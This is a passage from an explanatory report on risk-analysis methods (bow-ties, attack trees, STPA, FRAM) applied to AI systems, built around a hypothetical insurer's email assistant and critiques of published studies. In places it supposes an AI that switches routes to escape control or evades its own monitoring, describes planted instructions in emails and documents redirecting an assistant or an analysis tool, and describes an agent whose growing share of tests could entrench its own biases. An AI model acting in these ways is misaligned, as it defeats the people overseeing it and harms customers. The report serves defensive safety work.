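A larger problem is that the calculation keeps the chance of each threat fixed even when the barriers on other lines change. Several of the threats involve an AI system that may be choosing how to escape control. If developers strengthened the barriers against one method, such a system could try another, as a human attacker would. The calculation leaves out this switching, so it could overstate how much the stronger barriers reduce the overall risk.

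#### What the severity score measures

The study also reports an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which it describes as the severity if control has already been lost. On that reading, losing control of advanced AI would be fairly mild, and the study concludes that the reactive barriers work in most scenarios.

The study's own formula does not support this. For each of six consequences, it multiplies the chance of losing control by the failure probabilities of the reactive barriers and by a severity between 7 and 10, then adds the results. The score therefore already includes the 87 per cent chance that people keep control. With the most likely values for the barriers, the calculation is:

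*0.128 × 14.06 ≈ 1.80*

This is close to the published 1.85. The 14.06 is the part that applies after control is lost. It exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because it adds up six consequences that can occur together. On average, 1.6 of the six would get past their barriers, with an average severity of 8.7.

The interval around the score, 1.75 to 1.96, does not fit the formula either. In relative terms, it is only about half as wide as the interval for the chance of losing control, but it should be wider because the formula multiplies that chance by other independent uncertain numbers.

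The barrier figures suggest a much worse outcome than a score of 1.85 does. If the six consequences are independent, a loss of control has about an 85 per cent chance of leading to at least one of them. The three reactive barriers on the worst line, which covers human disempowerment and extinction, fail 70, 65 and 50 per cent of the time, so all three fail together in about 23 per cent of cases.

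## Accidents and attacks: safety use and security use compared

The bow-tie for losing control of AI has malicious misuse on one line and a rapidly self-improving AI on another, and the study calculated both in the same way. Safety engineers and security specialists can share such a diagram, but they make different assumptions about what causes harm and how much protection is enough. The table compares their usual approaches. Most of it follows a list by Risktec, a risk consultancy. Risktec gives no evidence for the list, but it describes common practice fairly well. The row on the direction of protection follows a distinction from Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023).

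| Point | Safety use | Security use |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Accidents and random events | Deliberate acts |
| Starting point | A hazard that could cause harm | A threat from somebody |
| Direction of protection | Protects the surroundings from the system | Protects the system from its surroundings |
| Predictability | Predictable in principle, within known limits | Less predictable, because the attacker chooses and can change his mind |
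| Enough protection | A set level, often in regulations | Whatever risk the organisation is willing to accept |

### Causes with and without intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) say that AI safety deals with unintended harm and AI security with deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message that has to arrive unchanged.

Suppose the email assistant's mail software downloads its list of approved addresses every morning. A checksum, which is a short number calculated from the list, shows whether a bad connection has garbled it. But an attacker who adds his own address can calculate a new checksum to match. To stop him, the company needs a message authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. Either control could appear on a bow-tie as "check that the list is unchanged", so a team that reuses an accident diagram for attacks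 has to consider how each barrier works as well as what it is for.

Risktec's point about predictability applies better to a valve with a known failure rate than to software. As Khlaaf explains, software fails because of design faults that take effect whenever certain conditions coincide, not at random like a worn part. For example, the assistant's document reader might skip its check for planted text when a file name is longer than 200 characters. This might happen by accident once in 100,000 emails and do no harm. Years of harmless operation are therefore weak evidence of how the check would perform against an attacker who has found the fault.

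### When protection is enough

In industrial safety, a team can often aim for a safety integrity level, which limits a safety function's probability of failure on demand. Under the standard IEC 61508, for instance, a level 2 function that is rarely needed must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. Security teams usually aim to keep risk within their organisation's risk appetite instead, and Risktec admits that this can make it hard to tell when they have done enough. Risktec does not mention that an organisation can also accept risks on behalf of people it has not consulted. For example, an insurer may be willing to accept a small chance of losing its customer list without asking the customers who would receive the scam calls.

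Borrowing a fixed level from industry would not solve this for AI. Khlaaf points out that developers cannot yet quantify a model's failures as engineers do for control equipment, so they cannot easily show that a model meets such a level. People also disagree about what the level should be. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that there is no consensus about many harms from AI like the consensus that an aircraft that could crash is unsafe. The insurer will have to choose a limit itself, and should at least state it in terms of customers harmed as well as its own losses.

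### Khlaaf's argument about direction

Khlaaf argues that companies have been using security methods for work that calls for safety methods. In her account, threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, usually by looking for ways somebody could expose the system's information, tamper with it or make it unavailable. Safety analysis protects the surroundings from the system, including when the system works as its designers intended. She concludes that safety methods are better suited to finding the harms an AI system could cause.

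An AI system can be the target of an attack, the tool of one, or itself the source of harm. The table classifies each case by the direction of harm, as Khlaaf does, and by intent, as Lin and colleagues do.

| Role of the AI system | Example | By direction | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An outsider copies the model's weights | Security | Security |
| Tool | A criminal has a public model write malicious code | Safety | Security |
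| Source | A scheduling assistant reveals an employee's medical appointment to colleagues by mistake | Safety | Safety |

The two classifications differ only when the AI is a tool, which is also where Khlaaf's argument is most useful. The criminal may be a paying customer who has not broken into anything. A threat model that covers only the developer's own systems would miss this misuse, because the model, its data and its availability are all intact. A safety analysis that treated him like any other customer would underestimate the risk, because he will reword his request when the model refuses. The analysis therefore needs both a safety engineer's concern for people outside the company who could be hurt and a security specialist's assumption that the user will adapt.

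An outsider's text changes what the email assistant does, and the assistant then harms the company and its customers. The left half of its bow-tie mostly shows how the assistant is protected from outside influence, and the right half shows how everything around it is protected from the harm it could cause. If the security team stopped its analysis at the central event and the safety team started there, each would cover only half of the diagram.

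A model that tries to evade its own monitoring is a safety problem under both classifications, because the harm comes from the system and there is no malicious person. But the model may adapt to the barriers, so the developer needs methods from security.

Khlaaf regards a threat as one kind of hazard, so a broad safety analysis can include threat models, and she does not want companies to give them up. Part of her criticism is that the scoring systems security teams use to rank vulnerabilities give subjective results. This is a fair objection to the scores, but not to threat modelling as a whole. Potter's threat sentences, for instance, include a harmful outcome and need no score.

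She also objects to how AI developers use the term "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack, but in AI the term often means trying to make a model produce harmful text. That kind of exercise tests the left side of a bow-tie and may leave the right side untested. The insurer should also find out whether anybody notices when the assistant obeys a planted instruction, and how long they take to respond.

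### Attack trees attached to a bow-tie

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys 14 ways to model accidents and attacks together, including a bow-tie that Abdo and colleagues published in 2018. The left half of this bow-tie is a fault tree, and the analyst can attach an attack tree to any of its basic events. For the email assistant, one basic event might be that the check on outgoing addresses is switched off. A faulty update could cause this by accident. An attack tree below the same event would show how somebody could steal an administrator's password and switch the check off deliberately. The analyst then gives each minimal combination of causes two likelihood ratings, one for safety and one for security.

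Calculating with such a diagram takes some care, because analysts usually treat an OR gate differently in the two kinds of tree. For accidents, they calculate the chance that at least one cause occurs. For attacks, they take the value of the attacker's best route. Suppose an accidental leak has a 10 per cent chance, and an attacker has two routes that would succeed 20 and 30 per cent of the time. If he is certain to attack but can try only once, the chance of a leak is:

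*1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37, or 37 per cent*

Treating all three causes as accidents would give a higher figure, about 50 per cent. That figure would be right if the attacker had time to try both routes and they succeeded or failed independently. Before choosing a formula, the analyst therefore has to decide how many attempts the attacker gets.

A more basic limitation of Abdo's diagram is that it can show attacks leading to accidents but not the reverse. For example, it cannot show a filter that crashes by itself and lets a hostile email through. As Kolb and colleagues point out, it also cannot represent a measure that helps one of safety and security but harms the other. Their standard example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. To show both effects, a diagram needs a way to represent an event not happening, which Abdo's lacks.

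### The INHIBIT gate

Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, put faults, attacks and barriers into one formal diagram. Each barrier is an INHIBIT gate with two inputs, an event and whatever would prevent it. The gate passes the event on only if the barrier fails. For a hostile email and a filter, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the results are:

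| Hostile email arrives | Filter stops it | Email reaches the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A structure function extends this to the whole left side of the bow-tie. Let *A* be the set of basic events that have happened, including barriers that worked. For any point *v* in the diagram, *f(v, A)* equals 1 in these cases and 0 otherwise:

- *v* is a basic event, and *v* is in *A*.
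- *v* is an OR gate, and *f(u, A) = 1* for at least one input *u*.
- *v* is an AND gate, and *f(u, A) = 1* for every input *u*.
- *v* is an INHIBIT gate with event *u₁* and barrier *u₂*, where *f(u₁, A) = 1* and *f(u₂, A) = 0*.

The analyst starts with the basic events and works towards the centre. If the result there is 1, the central event has happened.

This makes explicit the logic that an ordinary bow-tie already implies. As in an attack-defence tree, the barrier can itself be a small tree that includes attacks on it:

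*hostile email INHIBIT (filter INHIBIT stolen password)*

Here the stolen password disables the filter, and the email gets through. Arnaboldi and Aspinall also include accidents and, on the right side, a choice between possible responses. But their calculation, like Kordy's basic one, treats every barrier as either working or failing completely.

### Four relations between safety and security

Arnaboldi and Aspinall use this logic to express four relations that earlier researchers had identified. The examples in the table apply these relations to the email assistant.

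| Relation | How the diagrams join | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | An OR gate connects the two sets of causes | The customer list gets out through a software fault or a planted instruction |
| Dependence | An attack tree replaces a basic event in the fault tree | The address check is off because an attacker switched it off |
| Reinforcement | A response in one diagram becomes a barrier in another | After an attack, the company removes the assistant's permission to delete files, which also prevents accidental deletion |
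| Conflict | An exclusive choice allows one response or the other | Staff need the assistant's login to restore the system, but the security team wants to disable it |

To represent conflict, they use the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In their example, safety engineers want to log in to a server remotely to repair it, while security engineers want to disable remote login because an attacker could use it. If both teams act, the repair becomes impossible. They also observe that such conflicts arise almost only after the central event, when people respond to it. This is a good reason to use a bow-tie, because an ordinary fault tree or attack tree stops at that event.

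### The Facebook outage of 2021

Their example comes from 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for six or seven hours. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, during routine maintenance engineers ran a command that was supposed to check the capacity of the company's main network. Instead, it disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. An automatic audit should have stopped the command, but the audit tool had a bug.

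The outage also took down Facebook's DNS, the system that translates a website's name into a network address. This broke many of the internal tools that engineers would normally have used to fix such a problem. Facebook (2021) explained that its normal network access and separate emergency access were both down, so it sent people to the data centres. They lost time there because Facebook had, for security, made the buildings hard to get into and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access.

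Arnaboldi and Aspinall say that a security response disabled remote login and forced the engineers to go in person, but Facebook says the outage itself had cut off remote access. The repair therefore conflicted with security measures that were already in place. An ordinary bow-tie can show this conflict, with the locked buildings as an escalation factor on the barrier "engineers repair the equipment on site". In a separate diagram about intruders, the same locks would be a preventive barrier, so a team that drew only one of the diagrams would miss one of the locks' effects.

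Their formula for the accident has a more interesting problem:

*(server patch INHIBIT update check) AND (resolve DNS INHIBIT DNS check)*

Here "resolve DNS" means that the DNS servers could not find their own address, and "DNS check" is an automatic procedure that then removed them from the internet. The formula treats this procedure as a barrier, so if it worked, the second bracket is 0 and there is no outage. But by the paper's own description, the procedure did work, which is why the servers disappeared. An AND gate would have been correct. The mistake is easy to make because anyone drawing a bow-tie expects a safety procedure to be a barrier, not to cause harm by working.

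### A hypothetical conflict over a stop command

Suppose the insurer also has an AI agent that pays 20 small claims a minute, and the agent starts paying claims it should reject. The safety team wants any employee on duty to be able to stop it within half a minute, which would limit the damage to about 10 wrong payments. The security team wants two people to approve every stop, because otherwise an attacker with one stolen password could halt payments to thousands of customers. If it takes ten minutes to find the second person, the agent will make about 200 wrong payments before it stops.

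The stop command is a reactive barrier in the safety team's diagram and a threat in the security team's. Each team could improve its own diagram and make the other's worse without noticing. A reasonable compromise would let one person pause the agent but require two people to restart it or change its settings. An attacker could still pause payments for a while, but the company could reverse a pause more easily than 200 wrong payments.

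### Looking for unsafe commands

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks a chain of failures and barriers is the wrong starting point for complex systems. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which happened even though the protective devices worked as designed. While staff were restarting a reactor, an unexpected chemical reaction produced gas. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

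System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, is meant to find causes like this. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that nobody wants, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
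2. Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command, or its absence, would be unsafe.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise.

In the third step, the analyst asks four questions about every command. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out these questions. The table applies them to an employee who can block the assistant's messages to an outside address.

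| What if the employee... | Possible result |
|---|---|
| does not give the command? | The customer list goes to an attacker |
| gives it when it is unsafe? | A customer never hears that her claim needs another document |
| gives it at the wrong time? | The mail software has already sent the message |
| applies it for the wrong length of time? | The block expires after a day, and the attacker tries again |

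The fourth step might show that the mail software sends any message that nobody has reviewed within an hour. The list would then get out even though the software works and the employee does his job as he understands it. On a bow-tie, "employee's approval" would look like a reliable barrier unless somebody asked what happens when he doesn't review a message in time.

#### The security variant

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) recounts how Young and Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec. The steps are nearly the same, but the analyst also considers how an attacker could cause an unsafe command. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), STPA-Sec aims to control a system's vulnerabilities instead of brainstorming threats and reacting to them. This is useful against attacks that nobody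 has listed, since the analyst can find the one-hour rule without knowing how anyone might exploit it.

Leveson argues that ordinary STPA already covers deliberate causes because it looks for every scenario that leads to a loss. This is true of the requirements the analysis produces. For example, "Nothing leaves without approval" is a good rule whether the employee is at lunch or an attacker has kept him on the telephone. But intent matters when the company chooses how to enforce the rule, as the checksum example showed.

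A later version, STPA-SafeSec, adds requirements for security problems that do not affect safety, which the earlier methods left out. Pereira and colleagues combined STPA with a framework for threats and vulnerabilities to detect conflicts between safety and security requirements. Both methods could help with problems like the stop command.

### What STPA adds for AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In its example, a user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. Although nobody attacks the agent and each of its tools works, it moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

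The analysis starts with what people value. The user values privacy and colleagues value prompt news, so a leak of private information and a late notice both count as losses. Doshi and colleagues turned these losses into rules for software outside the model to enforce. An email to someone who is not attending an event may not contain the event's private details, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. The privacy rule applies whatever causes the agent to try to send the information, so it could also stop a planted instruction from extracting private details, provided they are labelled correctly.

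They then checked a simplified mathematical model of the agent. The checking software quickly found ways for private data to leak when the rules were absent, but with the rules in place it found no violation in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, but it applies only to the simplified model. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules, and a real system would also need reliable labels for what is private.

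#### Feedback loops and gradual change

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a more powerful agent, which writes code inside a company that develops advanced AI. They decided against bow-ties because they thought that bow-ties trace harm to the failure of individual parts, and that a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. The second reason is sound, but the first is somewhat unfair, since a deliberate attack can go on the left of a bow-tie even if no part has broken. The first reason applies better to the barriers, which a bow-tie shows as working or failing but never as the cause of harm.

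One unsafe command found with STPA is a shutdown order that comes after the agent has already done harm. The order might be late because the alert waited in a queue or the company's procedure took too long. A careful bow-tie team could also find this by asking whether the barrier is fast enough.

One of the study's other findings, from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), would be much harder to draw as a bow-tie. FRAM looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. The finding is that as the agent writes more of the company's code, it also writes more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its later code, so any consistent bias in its work could gradually become the standard for checking that work. This is a loop, whereas a bow-tie runs from left to right. The best a bow-tie team could do is add an escalation factor to the code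 review, and they would have to think of it without any prompt from the notation.

The study relied on public documents about a generic company, so it describes possible failures rather than ones that have happened. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best. An agent that deliberately evaded monitoring would violate that assumption. STPA does not depend on it, but neither method predicts which route an attacker would choose.

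In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list prompts for finding AI-specific causes and try them on an intelligence agency's use of AI agents to monitor chats. They say the approach works equally well for security losses, but leave open whether it would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

### Comparisons on the same system

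Few studies have applied both methods to one system. *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) did so for automated equipment that manages water quality in a small hydroponics installation. The bow-tie produced 22 preventive and 7 reactive barriers, while STPA produced 204 causal factors and 94 countermeasures. The fairest comparison is 29 barriers against 94 countermeasures, because causal factors are not safeguards. STPA's higher count also partly reflects its finer detail. The more important difference is that STPA found several hazards with no visible connection to any barrier on the bow-tie. The bow-tie, however, separated prevention from recovery more clearly.

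*Comparative Study of STPA and Bowtie Methods* examined a pipeline in Algeria and found that the methods complemented each other and together identified hazards more thoroughly. Neither comparison was about attackers. Leveson's best evidence for STPA comes from a fertiliser plant. A team of experts there used HAZOP, a structured review of what happens when a process deviates from its design, and produced 436 actions but missed a flaw that contributed to a hydrogen fire. This case did not test bow-ties, though it may be a good argument against relying on HAZOP alone.

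The methods can also work in sequence. *STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* used STPA to find risk scenarios for groups of robots, then bow-ties to evaluate them. The insurer could use STPA when it designs the assistant or changes its permissions, then put the most serious scenarios on a bow-tie that its staff can check every month.

### The cost of a longer list

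STPA takes much more work than a typical bow-tie workshop. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and too slow for rapid software development. Mylius reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects that, if corrected early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That was worth the effort for Google, but a small company may not have two engineers to spare.

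The analysts' judgement also affects the results. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different people working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They did not rank their findings because they had no data on how often such problems occur. A company given 94 unranked countermeasures still has to decide which to pay for.

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates parts of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use AI. The tool identifies the technologies in a device and the equipment connected to it, looks up known vulnerabilities, and has a language model write out the steps of possible attacks. In one example, an attacker alters a blood glucose reading on its way from the sensor to a model that calculates insulin doses. The model works as intended but recommends the wrong dose because the reading is false.

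Hallajiyan and colleagues tested the tool on five devices that the US regulator had cleared. Every technology it named was correct, as were 63.2 per cent of the vulnerabilities it retrieved. Another language model rated the attack scenarios 95.3 per cent accurate, and they took at most 192 seconds to generate. These figures don't measure how many attacks the tool missed. It retrieves only the ten most recent records for each search term, so it could easily miss an older flaw in a glucose meter, although Hallajiyan and colleagues say it finds all possible ways to exploit known vulnerabilities. The resulting attack steps could go straight into an attack tree, but because the tool relies on records of known vulnerabilities, it loses some of STPA's independence from lists of known attacks.

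*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and found that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. If the insurer gave such a tool the documents that came with a calendar connector, an instruction planted in them could make the tool leave the connector out. The insurer should therefore trust those documents no more than it trusts incoming email, and have a person check the finished control structure against the assistant's actual permissions.

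## How well people draw and use the diagrams

A team can follow every drawing rule for a bow-tie and still leave out an important threat, so the diagram's quality depends a lot on who draws it. Meland and colleagues tested this on cheating in exams, a subject their participants knew well.

### Cheating in a digital exam

Participants diagrammed cheating in an exam where students sit in one room and type their answers on their own laptops, in a browser that blocks other programs and websites. The researchers supplied the central event, "cheat during exam", and named the answers as the asset. Participants added threats, consequences and barriers with an online drawing tool.

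Three security experts each worked alone for about an hour. About 30 master's students in computer science, mostly in teams of two or three, spent half an hour on the task and handed in 13 diagrams. The students had heard a lecture on the notation and seen an example about somebody disrupting an exam, but had never drawn a bow-tie.

| | Experts (3 diagrams) | Students (13 diagrams) | Found by both groups |
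|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct threats | 12 | 14 | 7 |
| Distinct consequences | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Distinct preventive barriers | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Distinct reactive barriers | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Threats per diagram | 6 | 3.8 | |
| Preventive barriers per diagram | 5.3 | 3.2 | |
| Reactive barriers per diagram | 2 | 0.5 | |

As a group, the students listed about as many different items as the experts, but not the same ones. The experts concentrated on technical threats, while the students also listed old-fashioned cheating, such as notes hidden in a candy wrapper. The students' most common threat was a paper cheat sheet. Meland and colleagues recommend that security experts and ordinary users draw the diagram together. For the email assistant, this could mean inviting the insurer's claims staff, who know what a plausible fraudulent email looks like.

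The experts also differed in the threats they listed, and only four threats appeared in more than one expert's diagram. If no expert listed the same threat twice, the totals imply that only two of those four appeared in all three diagrams.

One expert forgot to add barriers. Without that diagram, the experts' averages rise to 8 preventive and 3 reactive barriers, so the gap between experts and students is wider than the table shows. Three of the 13 student diagrams had nothing on the right-hand side. The students also gave each threat a single barrier, while two experts gave most threats two or three. Meland and colleagues suggest that the students may not have realised the tool allowed more than one, or may have thought one was enough. The example they had seen may also have influenced them, since it contained only one reactive barrier (switching to paper).

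Teams drew one way of cheating differently. A student can run the exam browser inside a virtual machine, so that it locks down the simulated computer but not the real one. Two teams drew this as a threat, and a third drew it as an escalation factor on the browser's lockdown. Both choices are defensible because a single act carries out the cheating and defeats the barrier, as with an email worded to get past a filter. Two teams with the same idea can therefore produce different counts of threats.

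#### Estimating what everybody missed

The two groups together listed 12 + 14 − 7 = 19 distinct threats. Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and it gives a rough idea of how many threats were on nobody's diagram. The students found 7 of the experts' 12 threats. If they found the same share of all threats, the total is:

*14 × 12 / 7 = 24*

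That would leave about five threats that neither group found. This estimate could easily be too high, because experts and students looked in different places and so had less overlap, or too low, because some threats are obvious to everybody. The method gives no estimate for reactive barriers because the two groups found none in common.

A company could check its own diagrams for missing threats by having two people draw the left-hand side separately and compare their lists before combining them. A small overlap would suggest that many threats are still missing, but a large one might only mean that both people had read the same catalogue of attacks.

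### Limits of the exam experiment

Meland and colleagues could not randomly assign people to be students or experts. The groups also differed in size, time and whether people worked alone, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of expertise. The pooled totals favour the students, because they include 13 student diagrams and only three expert ones.

Meland and colleagues gave participants the central event because they knew from experience that people struggle to define it. This made the task easier, so the results give little evidence of whether a team could choose a good central event for an AI system, which is probably harder than choosing one for an exam.

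The study counted the barriers people listed but did not test whether they would stop anyone, so a weak rule counted as much as a strong lock. The researchers also did not survey participants about how easy the method was to use. They hypothesized that the notation has "a suitable expressiveness" for security, and found that people could use it to write down security ideas, which is useful to know but a fairly low bar.

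#### The comparison with misuse cases

Meland and colleagues compared the bow-ties with misuse case diagrams of an online shop for digital goods. The same three experts drew these on paper, as about 62 students had in earlier years. The students added an average of 9.6 elements per diagram with either method. The paper reports that the experts averaged 16.6 for bow-ties and 33.7 for misuse cases, but the counts in its table average 24.3 for misuse cases. Even with half as much time, the experts added more elements with misuse cases, probably because they knew that method better.

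The two experiments used different tasks, tools and students, so comparing them can't establish which method is better. In both, large numbers of beginners found many of the experts' threats but far fewer of their defences. For the online shop, the students found 17 of the experts' 18 hostile activities but only 5 of their 24 security measures. A company that wants a fuller list of threats can invite more people, but it will probably still need experts to identify the barriers.

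### Developers of AI agents

Lee and colleagues used the bow-tie as an interview aid for *The Perils of Agency*. They interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, most often in customer support, information technology or corporate services. In a session of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks, then drew a bow-tie for one of them. The table lists the most common kinds of control and some others relevant to attacks.

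| Control | Developers who described it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Making the agent less adaptable, for example with a fixed workflow | 15 |
| Checking the agent's actions, often with another model | 14 |
| Ordinary software practices, such as backups, monitoring and code review | 14 |
| Showing users the agent's steps or sources | 13 |
| Filtering data on the way in or out | 11 |
| Controlling which data and tools the agent may use | 9 |
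| Narrowing the agent's tools and surroundings, or making its actions reversible | 8 |
| Having a person confirm or change the agent's actions | 7 |

Nearly half the developers (17) worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models. One said that when you add a model to check another, "you are introducing another point of failure". Thirteen said that mature controls did not yet exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. A developer of a legal agent, for example, had almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct.

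Twenty-two developers said the controls required extra engineering work, including maintenance after release. Twelve described a loss of performance or usefulness, and six mentioned the cost of additional computing. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks outside their own team's work. In one case, an agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability that the tool's developers did not consider a priority, so the agent's team had to look for a workaround.

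#### How often attackers featured

Only a minority of developers raised deliberate attacks as a concern. Ten talked about attacks on the resources that an agent uses, but Lee and colleagues also counted accidents in this category, such as an agent that tried to delete a computer's root folder. Three talked about outsiders gaining control of the agent or its parts.

The paper's appendix lists the five risks that each developer ranked. Three of the available risks involve an attacker by definition: attacks on an agent's external resources, unauthorised use, and attacks that exploit misplaced trust between parts of a system. Of the 35 developers, 16 had at least one of these among their five. Each developer chose the subject of their bow-tie from their own five, so at most 16 diagrams could have had an explicit attack in the centre, and the real number is probably lower. Attackers could still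 have appeared as threats in the other diagrams, for instance in one about leaked data.

The remaining developers may still have considered attackers. The researchers drew each developer's five risks at random from those the developer had rated as relevant, and those depended on three broad principles the developer had chosen. One developer of a banking agent stressed that "every step" needed protection from prompt injection, but none of her five risks was an attack.

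The study is good evidence of which controls developers try and why they find them difficult, but weak evidence about the bow-tie itself, because Lee and colleagues had no comparison group using another method and did not assess whether the diagrams were complete. All the participants worked at one company and had already dealt with the risks of AI agents, so a typical developer may be less aware of those risks.

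### Experiments with other methods

Researchers have tested attack trees more often than bow-ties. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, describe two experiments, one with students and one with practitioners, in which people did better with attack trees than with misuse cases. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that people in one of these experiments found more threats with attack trees, but the difference was not statistically significant.

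In their own study of attack-defence trees, Schiele and Gadyatskaya gave the same tasks to 53 students with a strong background in computer science and 49 with very little. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they used the trees or what they thought of them. When the students drew a tree for a scenario of their own, the two groups' trees were similar in size and quality.

This is encouraging for a company that wants to involve managers, but groups of about 50 may be too small to reveal a modest difference. In an earlier study, Lallie and colleagues found that computer scientists did much better than others with both fault trees and attack graphs. A simple bow-tie has fewer symbols and rules than an attack-defence tree, so non-specialists can probably read one too, although neither study tested this.

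People also miss threats when they use other methods. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, sorts threats into six categories, such as tampering and denial of service. According to Schiele and Gadyatskaya's review, students who used it in one experiment listed mostly correct threats but missed many others. Studies of LINDDUN, a similar method for privacy, had the same result. The absence of a threat from these analyses was therefore weak evidence that the system did not face it.

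### Agreement between analysts

The small overlap among Meland and colleagues' three experts could have been due to chance. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) reports a larger test, in which 39 security experts in seven groups ranked the same routes of attack. Individuals' rankings varied considerably, and experts agreed much more within some groups than within others. Combining the rankings gave a more consistent result.

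Combining several people's answers can make the result more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If most experts underestimate a new kind of attack, the average will underestimate it too. Inexperienced analysts also share a bias. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022) cites earlier findings that novices report disproportionately many threats involving tampering, denial of service and disclosure of information, while experts report threats more evenly across the STRIDE categories.

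#### Missing branches

Readers of a finished diagram also have to judge what it leaves out, and people are bad at this. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the problem using a fault tree for a car that won't start (*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, 2012, a reprint of work from 1978). Some people saw the full tree, with branches including the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems", while others saw a version with three branches missing. Everyone then estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch.

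If the branches missing from a fault tree account for 40 breakdowns, people given that tree should put 40 more breakdowns under "all other problems" than people given the full one. In experiments, however, students and garage mechanics barely noticed that anything was missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully correct for the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and attributed much of the error to availability, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind.

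A bow-tie usually has no line for "all other threats". Adding one would acknowledge that the diagram is incomplete, but it might not help readers much, because the people in these experiments had such a branch and still underestimated it. Asking newcomers to list threats before they see the existing diagram may work better. The problem is probably worse with attacks than with cars, since an attacker looks for what the diagram leaves out.

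### Diagrams drafted by language models

A language model can draft threats and barriers in minutes, which makes it tempting to skip the workshop. The most detailed test of this is in *ThreatForest*, by Leo, Dykyi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026). Their tool reads an application's source code, proposes threats and draws an attack tree for them. It then matches each step to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and suggests a countermeasure. They ran the tool on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and compared the results with those from a single request to the same model.

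| | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Score for threats (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Score for attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Score for matching steps to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Score for countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Time per application | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The matching score is the share of matches that the raters thought defensible. On the other scores, 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good". ThreatForest produced far more steps, but the single request scored higher on everything except the trees. Somebody also has to check all 240 of ThreatForest's steps. For a chatbot, the only application built on generative AI, ThreatForest proposed twelve threats but drew only nine trees.

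The raters were language models too. Three of them scored each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the result. On a sample of items, a model from another family came within one grade of their score 97.6 per cent of the time, but gave exactly the same grade only about half the time. The scores do not depend on review by human experts, and Leo and colleagues acknowledge that models may share blind spots. This is a serious limitation because models often make the same mistakes. A company also can't use the scores to find threats that every model missed.

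#### Drafts of bow-ties and other analyses

In *ACE*, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested language models on producing bow-ties. They report a method that works for tables of component failures, and obstacles to using written accounts of accidents. A table of failures already contains much of the bow-tie's left-hand side, so the model mainly has to rearrange it. An insurer with a new AI assistant has no such table of attacks.

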